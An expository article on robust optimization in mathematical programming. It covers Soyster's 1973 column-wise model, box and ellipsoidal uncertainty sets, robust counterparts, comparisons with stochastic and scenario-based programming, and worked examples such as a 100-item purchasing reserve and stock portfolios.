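# Robust optimization with uncertainty sets

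## Linear programs, uncertain data and the robust counterpart

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for problems whose data are not known exactly. The modeller specifies a set of values that the data might take, then looks for the decision with the best guaranteed result among those that satisfy every constraint for all values in the set. The approach goes back to a 1973 note by Allen Soyster. It drew almost no attention for two decades, until researchers in integer programming and in convex optimization took it up independently around 1997. By then, designers of control systems had separately reached a similar worst-case view. Applications now include finance, energy, supply chains and structural engineering.

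### Linear programs, duality and dual norms

A linear program is the problem of minimizing a linear function under linear constraints. In matrix notation it reads

minimize cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b,

where the vector x holds the decisions, cᵀx is the objective (a total cost, say) and each row of Ax ≤ b is one constraint. A vector x that satisfies all the constraints is feasible, and a problem with no such vector is infeasible. MOSEK's *Linear optimization*, a chapter in a software company's modelling guide, starts from a very small case: minimize x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ when the three variables are nonnegative and sum to 1. The best choice puts everything on x₃ and gives the value −1.

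Every linear program has a dual, another linear program whose feasible points each give a bound on the original's optimal value. *Convex Optimization Notes*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the example of a student who wants to minimize 5x₁ + 4x₂, the strain of two kinds of work, subject to 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 9, with both variables nonnegative. The point (1, 4) is feasible and gives a strain of 21. Doubling the first constraint and adding the second gives 5x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 21, so no feasible point has a lower strain. The weights 2 and 1 are the solution of the dual problem. In general, the dual of minimizing cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b and x ≥ 0 is to maximize bᵀy subject to Aᵀy ≤ c and y ≥ 0. Weak duality means that bᵀy ≤ cᵀx for every feasible x and y. Strong duality means that, when the original problem has a finite optimum, the two problems have the same optimal objective value.

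A norm measures the length of a vector. The dual norm of x is the largest inner product xᵀv over all vectors v whose length in the original norm is at most 1. Suppose x = (3, −4) and the original norm is the largest absolute value of a vector's entries. Then each entry of v can be anything between −1 and 1, the best v is (1, −1), and the dual norm of x is 7, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If the original norm is instead the sum of absolute values, the best v is (0, −1) and the dual norm is 4, the largest absolute value. These two norms are dual to each other. The Euclidean norm is its own dual and gives 5 here.

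### Second-order cone and semidefinite programs

Protection against uncertain data often turns a linear program into something slightly harder. In a second-order cone program the objective is still linear, but a constraint may have the form

‖Fx + g‖ ≤ hᵀx + k,

with the Euclidean length of one linear expression on the left and another linear expression on the right. If the left side is zero, an ordinary linear constraint remains, so linear programs are a special case. The name comes from the set of pairs (u, t) with ‖u‖ ≤ t, which has the shape of an ice-cream cone. Solvers handle these problems well. Lobo, Vandenberghe and colleagues (1998), in *Applications of second-order cone programming*, reported that their type of algorithm typically needs between 5 and 50 iterations, almost regardless of the size of the problem.

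A semidefinite program is more general still. Its constraints require a symmetric matrix M, whose entries depend linearly on x, to be positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every vector z. Any second-order cone constraint can be written this way, but Lobo and colleagues advise against solving it in this form because each iteration becomes much slower. All three classes are conic programs, which minimize cᵀx subject to b − Ax lying in a given convex cone K. A linear program is the case where K is the cone of nonnegative vectors.

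### The nominal problem and its robust counterpart

The entries of A, b and c are the data of a linear program, and in practice they are seldom exact. Future demands and prices are unknown when the problem is solved, so the program uses forecasts instead. Measurements of material properties contain errors. *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (Nemirovski, 2012) describes a less obvious source of uncertainty, which is that even with perfect data, nobody can build or operate a device exactly as computed. If the plan calls for xⱼ and the workshop delivers (1 + ξⱼ)xⱼ, the effect on a constraint is the same as if xⱼ were exact and its coefficient were multiplied by 1 + ξⱼ.

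The traditional response is to insert best guesses and solve the problem as if they were true. This is the nominal problem. Robust optimization keeps the guesses but surrounds them with an uncertainty set U, the set of data values against which the decision needs protection. A convenient way to describe one uncertain coefficient is

aⱼ = āⱼ + δⱼζⱼ,

where āⱼ is the nominal value, δⱼ fixes the scale of the error and ζⱼ is the scaled deviation. The modeller then chooses which vectors ζ = (ζ₁, …, ζₙ) to guard against. More general versions let one deviation move many coefficients at once, as when a few economic factors drive the returns of a large number of assets.

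The robust counterpart is the problem of finding the best decision that satisfies the constraints for every data value in U. In *Robust Optimization*, the standard book on the subject, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski base this definition on three assumptions. First, all decisions are "here and now", so x must have fixed numerical values before the true data are known. Second, the decision maker is responsible for the consequences only when the data fall inside U. Third, the constraints are hard, so no violation is tolerated when the data are in U.

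The objective may be uncertain too. Since the spirit of the method is to guarantee a result, the natural measure of a decision is its worst cost over the set. An extra variable t moves this worst cost into the constraints:

minimize t subject to cᵀx ≤ t and Ax ≤ b, for every (c, A, b) in U.

For a given x, the smallest t that satisfies the first constraint is the worst-case cost of x, so the new problem is equivalent to the original. Its objective is t, which involves no uncertain data. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015) explain in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* that an uncertain right-hand side b can be handled similarly, by adding a variable fixed at −1 so that b becomes its uncertain coefficient.

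With exact data, a modeller can turn an inequality into an equation by adding a slack variable s ≥ 0 for the unused amount, but with uncertain data this can make the problem infeasible. Nemirovski takes the constraint (1 + ζ)x₁ + (2 + ζ)x₂ ≤ 4 − ζ with nonnegative variables. The point (1, 1) satisfies it whenever ζ is at most 1/3. Written as an equation, the constraint would need s = 1 − 3ζ at that point, and one fixed number cannot equal this for several values of ζ. No other nonnegative x₁ and x₂ satisfy the equation for more than one value of ζ with the same s either. So a rule such as "spending must not exceed the budget" has to stay an inequality, even if the optimal plan for exact data would spend the whole budget.

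### From infinitely many constraints to one maximum

If U contains a continuum of values, the words "for every" stand for infinitely many linear constraints on a finite number of variables. Problems of this kind are called semi-infinite, and no solver can accept such a list as it stands. But the constraints belonging to one row share a simple structure. The inequality aᵀx ≤ b holds for every a in the set exactly when it holds for the a that makes the left side largest. In terms of scaled deviations, with b certain, the whole family collapses to

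āᵀx + max (δ₁x₁ζ₁ + … + δₙxₙζₙ) ≤ b,

where the maximum runs over the chosen vectors ζ. (For a set without its boundary points, the least upper bound takes the place of the maximum.) The maximum is the protection level: the slack that the nominal constraint must keep so that the true one holds throughout the set. It depends on x, because a decision that leans heavily on badly known coefficients needs more slack.

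The remaining step is to express that maximum in a form a solver can use. If the allowed ζ are those of length at most r in some norm, the protection level is r times the dual norm of the vector (δ₁x₁, …, δₙxₙ), by the definition of the dual norm. If linear inequalities describe the set, the maximum is a linear program, and strong duality replaces it with a minimum of equal value. This minimum is at most b if a single feasible dual point has value at most b, so the solver can search for x and the dual point together. Whether a counterpart is tractable, meaning solvable in time that grows polynomially with its size, depends on both the constraint and the set.

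The robust counterpart depends only on the range of values that each constraint's own data can take, and ignores links between the data of different constraints. It can therefore be infeasible even when every instance has a solution. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, give an example with two nonnegative variables that must sum to 1, and the constraints a₁x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + a₂x₂ ≥ 1. The coefficients a₁ and a₂ lie between 1/2 and 3/2 and add up to 2. At least one of them is therefore 1 or more, so either (1, 0) or (0, 1) is feasible. A decision fixed in advance must satisfy the first constraint when a₁ = 1/2 and the second when a₂ = 1/2, although the two values never occur together. Adding those two worst cases gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4/3, which contradicts the sum of 1, so the robust counterpart is infeasible.

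Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also proved that the robust optimum equals the optimum of the worst instance if the data of each constraint vary independently of the others' (constraint-wise uncertainty) and some bounded region contains the feasible sets of all instances. Without constraint-wise uncertainty, the robust optimum can be worse than the optimum of every instance.

### The contrast with stochastic programming

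Stochastic programming, the older approach, treats the uncertain data as random. Its closest relative to a robust constraint is the chance constraint, which Charnes, Cooper and Symonds introduced in 1958. It requires

Prob(aᵀx ≤ b) ≥ 1 − ε

for a small tolerance ε. Other stochastic models allow violations and charge a penalty for them in the objective. Sensitivity analysis, another traditional tool, addresses a different question: it measures how an already computed solution responds to small changes in the data, and does not look for a safer one.

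A chance constraint looks less demanding than a robust one because it ignores the rarest cases, but it requires a probability distribution, and Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that modellers usually have one. An engineer may know how measurements scatter around a true value, but the decision requires the distribution of the true value given the measurement. For a single problem with fixed but unknown data, that distribution may not make sense. A Bayesian would supply a prior distribution, but that would also have to be guessed. Estimating a general distribution over many coefficients from observations also takes an unrealistic amount of data.

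Computation is the other difficulty. Merely evaluating the probability in a chance constraint is NP-hard, which rules out a polynomial-time method unless P = NP, even when the deviations are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The set of feasible decisions is often non-convex as well, so that a search can get stuck far from the optimum. The main exception is Gaussian data. If a has mean ā and covariance matrix Σ, and the required probability η is at least one half, the chance constraint becomes

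āᵀx + Φ⁻¹(η)‖Σ^(1/2)x‖ ≤ b,

where Φ⁻¹(η) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable stays below with probability η. This is a second-order cone constraint. Lobo and colleagues derived it side by side with the robust constraint for an ellipsoidal set, and the two have the same form: a nominal term plus a multiple of a Euclidean length.

The two approaches also coincide in an extreme case. Suppose the modeller knows only that the distribution belongs to some family, and requires the chance constraint to hold for every member. If the family contains all distributions on U, it includes those that put all their probability on a single point, so the constraint must hold at every point of U, as in the robust counterpart.

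### When "for every value" is a reasonable demand

Physical balances provide the strongest argument for hard constraints, because even rare violations can be serious. A chemical plant breaks raw materials into components and recombines them in stages, and no stage can use more of a component than the previous stage produced. The composition of the raw material varies from batch to batch. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, point out that violating such a balance can stop the process. They make the same argument for load-bearing structures, where a small unplanned force can cause a very large deformation.

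The demand is much weaker when a system serves many people over a long time. A call centre that leaves a known small fraction of callers waiting too long may be working as intended, and its arrivals provide plenty of data for estimating a distribution. Communications and mass production are similar, and Nemirovski accepts that worst-case decisions there can be too conservative to be practical. Single, unrepeatable decisions are harder to classify. Ben-Tal and colleagues compare a weekly lottery, which a regular player enters hundreds of times, with a pension, which each person draws once, and conclude that probabilities mean much less to the pensioner. This seems too strong, since people sensibly consider the odds when insuring a single house. Still, the comparison is a fair warning against reading a 99 percent guarantee as if each person had many pensions over which the failures would average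 out.

A robust solution is guaranteed only for data values in U, and someone has to choose U. A design that is safe for errors of up to 15 percent may fail at 15.1 percent. The usual remedy is to add a margin. Bridge engineers make bars 30 to 50 percent thicker than calculations require, and the equivalent in robust optimization is to enlarge U. The practical question is then how much a larger set worsens the optimal objective value, which a small purchasing problem can illustrate.

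### A reserve for 100 purchases

A planner must buy 100 items, and the only decision is the reserve t, the money set aside to pay for them. Each item has a nominal cost of 1, but the true cost may differ by up to 0.2 either way, so item i costs 1 + 0.2ζᵢ with ζᵢ between −1 and 1. The nominal problem gives t = 100. If the errors ζᵢ are independent and follow continuous distributions symmetric about zero, that reserve falls short half the time.

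The robust counterpart asks for the smallest t such that

t ≥ 100 + 0.2(ζ₁ + ζ₂ + … + ζ₁₀₀)

for every vector of deviations in the chosen set. The protection level is therefore 0.2 times the largest sum of deviations that the set allows. A set containing only ζ = 0 adds nothing and returns the nominal reserve of 100. An overrun here would be awkward but hardly fatal, so a planner could reasonably hesitate over how much protection to buy. The oldest robust model leaves no room for that hesitation: it lets all 100 costs reach their upper limits at once.

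## Soyster's model and full protection, 1973 to 1995

Planning for the worst case is older than robust optimization. Between 1939 and 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald developed the maximin rule, which selects the decision whose worst outcome is best. Suppose a walker rates a walk without an umbrella at 5 in sunshine and −9 in rain, and a walk with an umbrella at 1 and −5. The worst outcomes are −9 and −5, so under the rule the walker takes the umbrella, however unlikely rain is. When the outcomes are costs, the rule selects the decision with the smallest maximum cost, and the robust counterpart applies this to problems with constraints.

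### Columns that vary in convex sets

A linear program can describe activities that share scarce resources. The variable xⱼ is the level of activity j, and the j-th column of the constraint matrix lists how much of each resource one unit of that activity uses. Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, let each column lie anywhere in a set Kⱼ, and replaced the list of available amounts with a resource set K. All these sets are convex, meaning that they contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. The problem is to maximize c·x subject to

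x₁K₁ + x₂K₂ + … + xₙKₙ ⊆ K, with every xⱼ ≥ 0.

The sum of sets on the left contains every vector formed by taking one column from each Kⱼ, multiplying it by xⱼ and adding the results. If K consists of all vectors no larger than b, the requirement becomes x₁a₁ + … + xₙaₙ ≤ b for every choice of columns aⱼ from Kⱼ. This is a robust constraint as defined in the previous section.

Let a*ᵢⱼ be the least upper bound of the i-th entry over all columns in Kⱼ, let A* be the matrix of these bounds, and suppose that they are all finite. Soyster proved that x satisfies the infinite family of constraints exactly when it satisfies the ordinary linear constraints A*x ≤ b and x ≥ 0.

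One direction is short. Suppose x ≥ 0 satisfies A*x ≤ b, and take any columns a₁, …, aₙ from their sets. Then aᵢⱼ ≤ a*ᵢⱼ in each row i. Multiplying by xⱼ preserves the inequality because xⱼ is not negative, so

aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ ≤ a*ᵢ₁x₁ + … + a*ᵢₙxₙ ≤ bᵢ.

For the other direction, suppose x satisfies the constraints for every choice of columns. Fix a row i and a small number ε > 0. Each Kⱼ contains a column whose i-th entry is at least a*ᵢⱼ − ε, by the definition of a least upper bound. Since the columns vary independently, all n of these columns can occur together in one instance. Row i of that instance gives

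(a*ᵢ₁ − ε)x₁ + … + (a*ᵢₙ − ε)xₙ ≤ bᵢ.

This holds for every positive ε, so letting ε go to zero gives row i of A*x ≤ b. The other rows follow in the same way, each with its own choice of columns.

The resulting program has the same number of variables and constraints as the nominal one. Setting it up requires one maximization over Kⱼ for each entry, which is often trivial. For example, if Kⱼ is a ball of radius r around the nominal column, every entry of that column increases by r.

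Kⱼ affects the result only through the largest value it allows for each entry. Suppose one unit of an activity takes 3 hours in total, with between 1 and 2 hours on one machine and the rest on another. Both entries of its column in A* are then 2, which adds up to 4 hours although the activity takes only 3. The theorem is still correct, because a plan fixed in advance must leave enough time on each machine for that machine's worst case.

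Column-wise uncertainty is conservative because the columns vary independently, so all the coefficients in one constraint can reach their maxima together. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call it extremely conservative for this reason. A modeller who instead chooses a set for each row can exclude such combinations, but the robust counterpart is then typically no longer a linear program.

### Interval data and the box counterpart

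Soyster's proof needs nonnegative variables. When xⱼ is negative, a larger coefficient makes the left side smaller, so the worst value is the lowest one. The interval version handles both signs. Let each coefficient of a constraint lie between āⱼ − δⱼ and āⱼ + δⱼ, independently of the others, so that the scaled deviations ζⱼ fill the box −1 ≤ ζⱼ ≤ 1. The protection level is the maximum of

δ₁x₁ζ₁ + … + δₙxₙζₙ

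over this box set. No term can exceed δⱼ|xⱼ|, and it reaches that value at ζⱼ = 1 if xⱼ is positive and at ζⱼ = −1 if xⱼ is negative. A box allows all these choices at once, so the robust constraint is

āᵀx + δ₁|x₁| + … + δₙ|xₙ| ≤ b.

The dual-norm rule from the previous section gives the same formula.

Substituting xⱼ = pⱼ − qⱼ, with pⱼ and qⱼ nonnegative, removes the absolute values. The constraint then requires the sum of the terms (āⱼ + δⱼ)pⱼ − (āⱼ − δⱼ)qⱼ to be at most b. A solution with both pⱼ and qⱼ positive merely keeps more slack than necessary. An uncertain right-hand side takes its lowest value, and the objective coefficients split in the same way as the others. In an exercise, Ben-Tal and colleagues ask readers to show that a problem with m constraints and n variables keeps its m constraints and needs 2n nonnegative variables. Full protection therefore adds little computation,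 but it worsens the objective value.

### The 100 purchases under full protection

In the purchasing problem, the protection level is 100 × 0.2 = 20, so the reserve rises from 100 to 120. By Soyster's theorem, pricing every item at its maximum of 1.2 and adding up the prices gives the same answer directly.

No uncertainty set within the same error bounds can require a reserve above 120, because every such set is part of the box. If the errors are independent, 120 is also far more than the planner is ever likely to need. Suppose each item costs either 0.8 or 1.2, with equal probability. The chance that all 100 items cost 1.2 is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A reserve of 110, with half the extra money, falls short only when more than 75 items cost 1.2, which happens about once in 11 million cases. If the errors are instead spread evenly over the interval, the probability of needing the full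 120 is zero.

These figures hold only if the costs vary independently. If a single cause, such as a fuel price, moves all the costs together, every item can be expensive in half of all cases, and the planner then needs all 120. A planner who knows the error bounds but not how the errors are related has a good reason to use the box.

The box also does not account for the benefit of diversification. In a portfolio problem from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, an investor divides one dollar among 150 shares with independent returns, where the shares with higher expected returns are also riskier. Under the box, the best policy puts the whole dollar into the share with the highest worst-case return. In this example that is the safest share, which has an expected gain of 15 percent and a guaranteed gain of 12.7 percent. An equal split has an expected gain of 17.5 percent, but its worst case in the box,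 with all 150 returns at their minimum, is a loss of about 2 percent. In 3,600 simulations the equal split never gained less than 11 percent.

### Inexact linear programming

The few papers that followed Soyster's note used the name inexact linear programming. Soyster (1974), in *A Duality Theory for Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints*, also let the objective vector c vary in a convex set C, and sought to maximize the smallest value of c·x over C. Soyster formulated a dual problem whose feasible solutions give upper bounds on this guaranteed value, and whose optimal solution reduces the original to an ordinary linear program. Falk (1976), in *Exact Solutions of Inexact Linear Programs*, studied the case where only the objective is uncertain, and gave stronger conditions for recognizing an optimal solution that a computer can check.

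A small example shows why such conditions are useful. The problem is to maximize c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ over nonnegative variables that sum to 1, where c₁ and c₂ sum to 2 and each lies between 1/2 and 3/2. The decision (1/2, 1/2) guarantees a value of 1. The least favourable objective is c = (1, 1), because with any other objective a decision maker who knew the coefficients could achieve more than 1. But with c = (1, 1) every feasible decision has the value 1, including (1, 0), which guarantees only 1/2. Solving the linear program for the worst objective can therefore return a decision with a lower guaranteed value than (1/2, 1/2).

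Pomerol (1979), in *Constraint Qualifications for Inexact Linear Programs*, gave two examples showing that Soyster's duality results are not generally true, and proved a duality theorem under an additional condition. Such conditions, called constraint qualifications, are common in convex optimization, where strong duality can fail in ways that it cannot in linear programming. The theorem about A* is unaffected because its proof does not use duality. Singh (1982), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints*, extended the model to generalized linear programs and to fractional programs, whose objective is a ratio.

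Soyster returned to duality four decades after the first note. Soyster and Murphy (2013), in *A unifying framework for duality and modeling in robust linear programs*, associated two pairs of dual programs with each robust linear program, one with an "ultra-conservative" original and one with an "ultra-optimistic" original. They also found that row-based uncertainty in the original corresponds to column-based uncertainty in the dual, because the dual uses the transposed matrix.

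When uncertainty is constraint-wise and the feasible sets are bounded, the robust optimum of a minimization problem equals the highest optimum of any instance. By strong duality, each instance's optimum equals the maximum of its dual. The robust optimum therefore equals the value of the optimistic dual, in which the data may take their most favourable values. Gorissen, Blanc and colleagues later turned this relationship into a method in *Deriving robust and globalized robust solutions of uncertain linear programs*. They solve the optimistic dual and recover the robust decision from its solution, which makes some previously intractable uncertainty sets usable.

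### Scenarios and penalties

The name "robust optimization" first became prominent with a different model. Mulvey, Vanderbei and Zenios (1995), in *Robust Optimization of Large-Scale Systems*, described the uncertain data by a finite list of scenarios, each with a probability. Design variables x are fixed in advance, while control variables yₛ can adapt to scenario s. An error vector zₛ records by how much the constraints fail in that scenario. The model is

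minimize σ(x, y₁, …, y_S) + ωρ(z₁, …, z_S)

subject to Bₛx + Cₛyₛ + zₛ = eₛ for every scenario s, along with the constraints that involve no uncertainty.

The function σ summarizes the costs across scenarios and may be the expected cost, the highest cost, or the expected cost plus a multiple of the variance. The function ρ penalizes constraint violations, and the weight ω sets how much this penalty counts relative to σ. Mulvey and colleagues call a solution "solution robust" if it stays close to optimal in all scenarios, and "model robust" if it stays almost feasible.

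They demonstrate the model by finding the cheapest adequate diet when the calcium content of navy beans is uncertain. The nominal value is 11.4 units per dollar, and 13 equally likely scenarios range from 9.5 to 12.5. If the eater tolerates an error of 0.02 units in total calcium intake, the nominal diet needs correcting in 10 of the 13 scenarios. With ω = 5, the diet needs no correction in any scenario and costs 4 percent more. A hard constraint on minimum calcium would instead have required the diet to be adequate even with beans at 9.5 units per dollar.

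Another of their examples comes much closer to the robust counterpart. The lightest tower designed for a constant wind from the left partly stands on a single point, because the wind in the model holds it up. Adding a scenario with wind from the right gives a sensible design. Bars that can carry the loads in both scenarios can also carry infinitely many other loads. If forces f₁ and f₂ balance the loads λ₁ and λ₂ within the strength of the bars, then pf₁ + qf₂ balances pλ₁ + qλ₂ within the same strength, for any nonnegative p and q with a sum of at most 1.

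In general, though, the penalty model does not guarantee that the constraints will hold, because it penalizes violations rather than forbidding them. Its results also depend on the list of scenarios and the probabilities. Mulvey and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides neither a correct value for ω nor a way to choose the scenarios. The method can also be slow. AFIRO, a standard test problem, took 0.3 seconds as an ordinary linear program, 28.5 seconds with 40 scenarios and four and a half hours with 300. A box counterpart would have been only slightly larger than the original problem.

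Ben-Tal and Nemirovski tested the penalty model on their 150 shares, with ω = 100 and randomly drawn scenarios. With a single scenario, the predicted gain was 49 percent, but the chosen portfolio lost money in half of the 400 simulations. With 16 scenarios, it lost money in 7 percent of the simulations, and with 64 or more it never did. Even with 256 scenarios, the standard deviation of the return was 0.030, against 0.017 for the equal split, which was also the solution for an ellipsoidal set. The test covered one problem and one penalty weight, chosen by the proponents of a rival method, and a modeller who picked the scenarios carefully might have needed fewer. Still, the results confirm that the choice of scenarios, which the method leaves open, can determine whether it gives any protection.

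### Two decades of neglect

Nemirovski writes that researchers completely ignored robust optimization for over two decades after its birth. Ben-Tal and colleagues count two publications on the subject in that period. Both accounts are too low, since there were at least four papers, by Soyster, Falk, Pomerol and Singh. But these were mostly short technical notes, concerned more with duality than with applications, and they had spread little by 1995. In a paper that year, Mulvey and colleagues cited two articles on electricity planning that Soyster co-wrote, but not his 1973 note, and they dismissed worst-case models as very conservative and potentially expensive.

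The usual explanation for the neglect, conservatism, is plausible. The theorem may also have contributed, because it reduces full protection to inserting the worst value of every coefficient, which leaves no new kind of problem to solve. Computation was another obstacle, since ellipsoidal sets lead to second-order cone programs, and methods for solving large ones arrived only in the 1990s. But computation cannot fully explain the neglect, because a limit on the sum of the scaled deviations would also have been less conservative than the box and requires only linear programming.

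## Ellipsoidal uncertainty sets, 1997 to 1999

The revival of the late 1990s began when Ben-Tal and Nemirovski gave each constraint, or row, its own uncertainty set. Soyster's column-wise sets let all the coefficients of one constraint reach their worst values together, a case that a row-wise set can exclude. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski favoured the ellipsoid, a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions.

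Laurent El Ghaoui, Hervé Lebret and François Oustry independently developed the same approach, mainly for semidefinite programs. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski learned of their papers while writing *Robust Convex Optimization*. One of these papers, *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data* (El Ghaoui and Lebret, 1997), is about fitting linear models to inexact data.

### One constraint over an ellipsoid

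The ellipsoidal set contains every vector of scaled deviations with

ζ₁² + ζ₂² + … + ζₙ² ≤ Ω².

In an ellipsoidal set, one deviation can be large only if the others are small. The modeller chooses the number Ω, which determines the size of the set. With Ω = 1 the set is the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the box −1 ≤ ζⱼ ≤ 1, and with Ω = √n it is the smallest ellipsoid that contains the box.

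Let wⱼ = δⱼxⱼ, the largest error that coefficient j can cause in the constraint when ζⱼ = 1. The protection level is the maximum of wᵀζ over the set. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths, so

wᵀζ ≤ ‖w‖‖ζ‖ ≤ Ω‖w‖.

Unless w is zero, the vector ζ = Ωw/‖w‖ belongs to the set and reaches this value. The maximum is therefore exactly Ω‖w‖, and the robust constraint is

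āᵀx + Ω√(δ₁²x₁² + … + δₙ²xₙ²) ≤ b.

Moving āᵀx to the other side gives a second-order cone constraint ‖Fx + g‖ ≤ hᵀx + k, where F is the diagonal matrix with entries Ωδⱼ, g = 0, h = −ā and k = b. The counterpart needs no extra variables.

For w = (3, 4) and Ω = 1, the protection level is 5, compared with 7 for the box. The worst vector in the ellipsoid is (0.6, 0.8), which puts the larger deviation on the coefficient with the larger entry in w.

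If several coefficients depend on common causes, the row becomes ā + Pζ, where each column of the matrix P describes the effect of one cause. The same argument gives the protection level Ω‖Pᵀx‖. As Lobo and colleagues point out, this term discourages large values of x in directions where the data are very uncertain.

### Mean plus Ω standard deviations

The formula also has a statistical meaning. Suppose the row a is random, with mean ā and covariance matrix V. The left side of the constraint, aᵀx, then has mean āᵀx and standard deviation √(xᵀVx). An engineer who follows the three-sigma rule ignores anything more than three standard deviations from the mean, and so requires

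āᵀx + 3√(xᵀVx) ≤ b.

This is the robust counterpart over the ellipsoid of all a with (a − ā)ᵀV⁻¹(a − ā) ≤ 9. Using a multiple Ω other than 3 replaces the 9 with Ω². For Gaussian data, the multiple determines the exact probability of a violation.

A modeller often knows much less than the full distribution of the deviations ζⱼ. Suppose only that they are independent, lie between −1 and 1, and have distributions symmetric about zero. Then the total error in the constraint, S = wᵀζ, exceeds Ω‖w‖ with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2).

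The proof starts from Markov's inequality: a nonnegative random quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Applying this to exp(sS), for any s > 0, gives

Prob(S > Ω‖w‖) ≤ exp(−sΩ‖w‖) · E[exp(sS)].

Since the deviations are independent, E[exp(sS)] is the product of the means E[exp(swⱼζⱼ)]. Write u for swⱼ. By symmetry, exp(uζⱼ) and exp(−uζⱼ) have the same mean, which is therefore also the mean of their average, cosh(uζⱼ). This average is largest when ζⱼ is 1 or −1, so its mean is at most cosh(u). And cosh(u) ≤ exp(u²/2), as the power series show: the coefficient of u²ᵏ is 1/(2k)! on the left and 1/(2ᵏk!) on the right, which is at least as large. Multiplying the n bounds gives

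Prob(S > Ω‖w‖) ≤ exp(−sΩ‖w‖ + s²‖w‖²/2).

The right side is smallest at s = Ω/‖w‖, where it equals exp(−Ω²/2). Nemirovski proves the same bound without assuming symmetry, for independent bounded errors with mean zero.

A decision that satisfies the robust constraint therefore violates the true one with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2). This makes the counterpart a safe approximation of a chance constraint, meaning that it is easier to solve and all its solutions also satisfy the chance constraint. For a tolerance ε, the modeller sets Ω = √(2 ln(1/ε)), which is about 3.03 for 1 percent and 5.26 for one in a million.

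The bound applies to one constraint at a time. If k constraints must all hold, the modeller can divide the tolerance by k, since the probability that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their individual probabilities of failing. For 1,000 constraints and a total tolerance of 1 percent, this raises Ω only from 3.03 to 4.80.

### The 100 purchases at Ω = 3

In the purchasing problem every wᵢ is 0.2, so ‖w‖ = 0.2 × √100 = 2 and the protection level is 2Ω. With Ω = 3 the planner adds 6 to the nominal reserve of 100, compared with 20 for full protection. If the errors are independent and symmetric, a reserve of 106 falls short with probability at most exp(−4.5), or about 1.1 percent.

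The table compares the bound with the exact probability in the case where each item costs either 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability.

| Ω | Extra reserve | Bound on the probability of a shortfall | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 61% | 14% |
| 2 | 4 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 6 | 1.1% | 0.09% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.034% | 0.0016% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0004% | 0.000009% |

At Ω = 3 the bound is about twelve times too high. If the errors are instead spread evenly over their intervals, the true probability is below one in 10 million. This caution makes the reserve larger than it needs to be, but still far smaller than the box requires, and the advantage over the box grows with the number of items. For 10,000 items, the box adds 2,000 to the reserve and the ellipsoid with Ω = 3 adds 60.

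When each cost is either 0.8 or 1.2, every ζᵢ is 1 or −1, so the vector ζ always has length 10. The ellipsoid contains only vectors of length up to 3, so it contains none of the possible outcomes. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski stress that the ellipsoid does not approximate the range of the data. It works because the constraint depends only on a weighted sum of the errors, which is usually small even when each error is as large as it can be.

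A set that contained the data most of the time would have to be much larger than the ellipsoid, which is only 6 across. Any set that includes more than half of the 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes must include two exact opposites, and these are a distance of 20 apart. The ellipsoid is therefore better understood as a device for computing a margin. It does not fit the usual interpretation of an uncertainty set as the data values for which the decision maker accepts responsibility.

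### Combining intervals and ellipsoids

An ellipsoid can also be too cautious. Suppose the planner buys one machine at a nominal cost of 50, with an error of up to 10, and 50 small items at a nominal cost of 1, each with an error of up to 0.2. Full protection adds 10 + 50 × 0.2 = 20. The ellipsoid with Ω = 3 adds

3√(10² + 50 × 0.2²) ≈ 30.3,

which is more than the worst possible overrun. The ellipsoid allows the machine's scaled deviation to be almost 3, although it can never exceed 1.

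The remedy is to keep only the vectors that belong to both sets, those with −1 ≤ ζⱼ ≤ 1 for every j and ‖ζ‖ ≤ Ω. To find the protection level, split w into two parts, w − u and u, and use the box to bound the first part and the ellipsoid to bound the second. For every ζ in the combined set,

wᵀζ ≤ |w₁ − u₁| + … + |wₙ − uₙ| + Ω‖u‖.

By convex duality, the best choice of u makes the right side equal to the maximum of wᵀζ. The robust constraint therefore requires āᵀx plus the right side to be at most b for some u, and the solver chooses u together with x. In the example, the best split puts 9.5 of the machine's possible error of 10 into the box part and everything else into the ellipsoid part, so the extra reserve is 9.5 + 3 × 1.5 = 14.

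The smaller set keeps the same probability guarantee. The true errors always lie in the box, so the first part of the split cannot exceed its bound. The constraint can fail only if uᵀζ exceeds Ω‖u‖, which has probability at most exp(−Ω²/2). The plain ellipsoid therefore has no statistical advantage when the errors have known bounds, although it gives a slightly simpler program.

Nemirovski tests the combined set on a portfolio of 200 assets. One is a bank deposit that pays a guaranteed 5 percent. The other 199 have expected returns of up to 35 percent, but each could return less than the deposit. Under the box set, the best policy is therefore to keep all the money in the deposit. Under the combined set with a tolerance of 0.5 percent (Ω ≈ 3.255), the best portfolio includes many assets and earns at least 12.0 percent with a probability of at least 99.5 percent.

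In a million simulations where every return took one of its two extreme values, the portfolio missed this target about a tenth as often as the tolerance allowed. Nemirovski then lowered Ω to 2.589, which raised the target to 14.7 percent, and the simulated risk of missing it was still only 0.47 percent. Lowering Ω recovers some of the return lost to the loose bound, but the lower value relies on simulations with one assumed distribution, whereas the original guarantee holds for every distribution with the given means and ranges.

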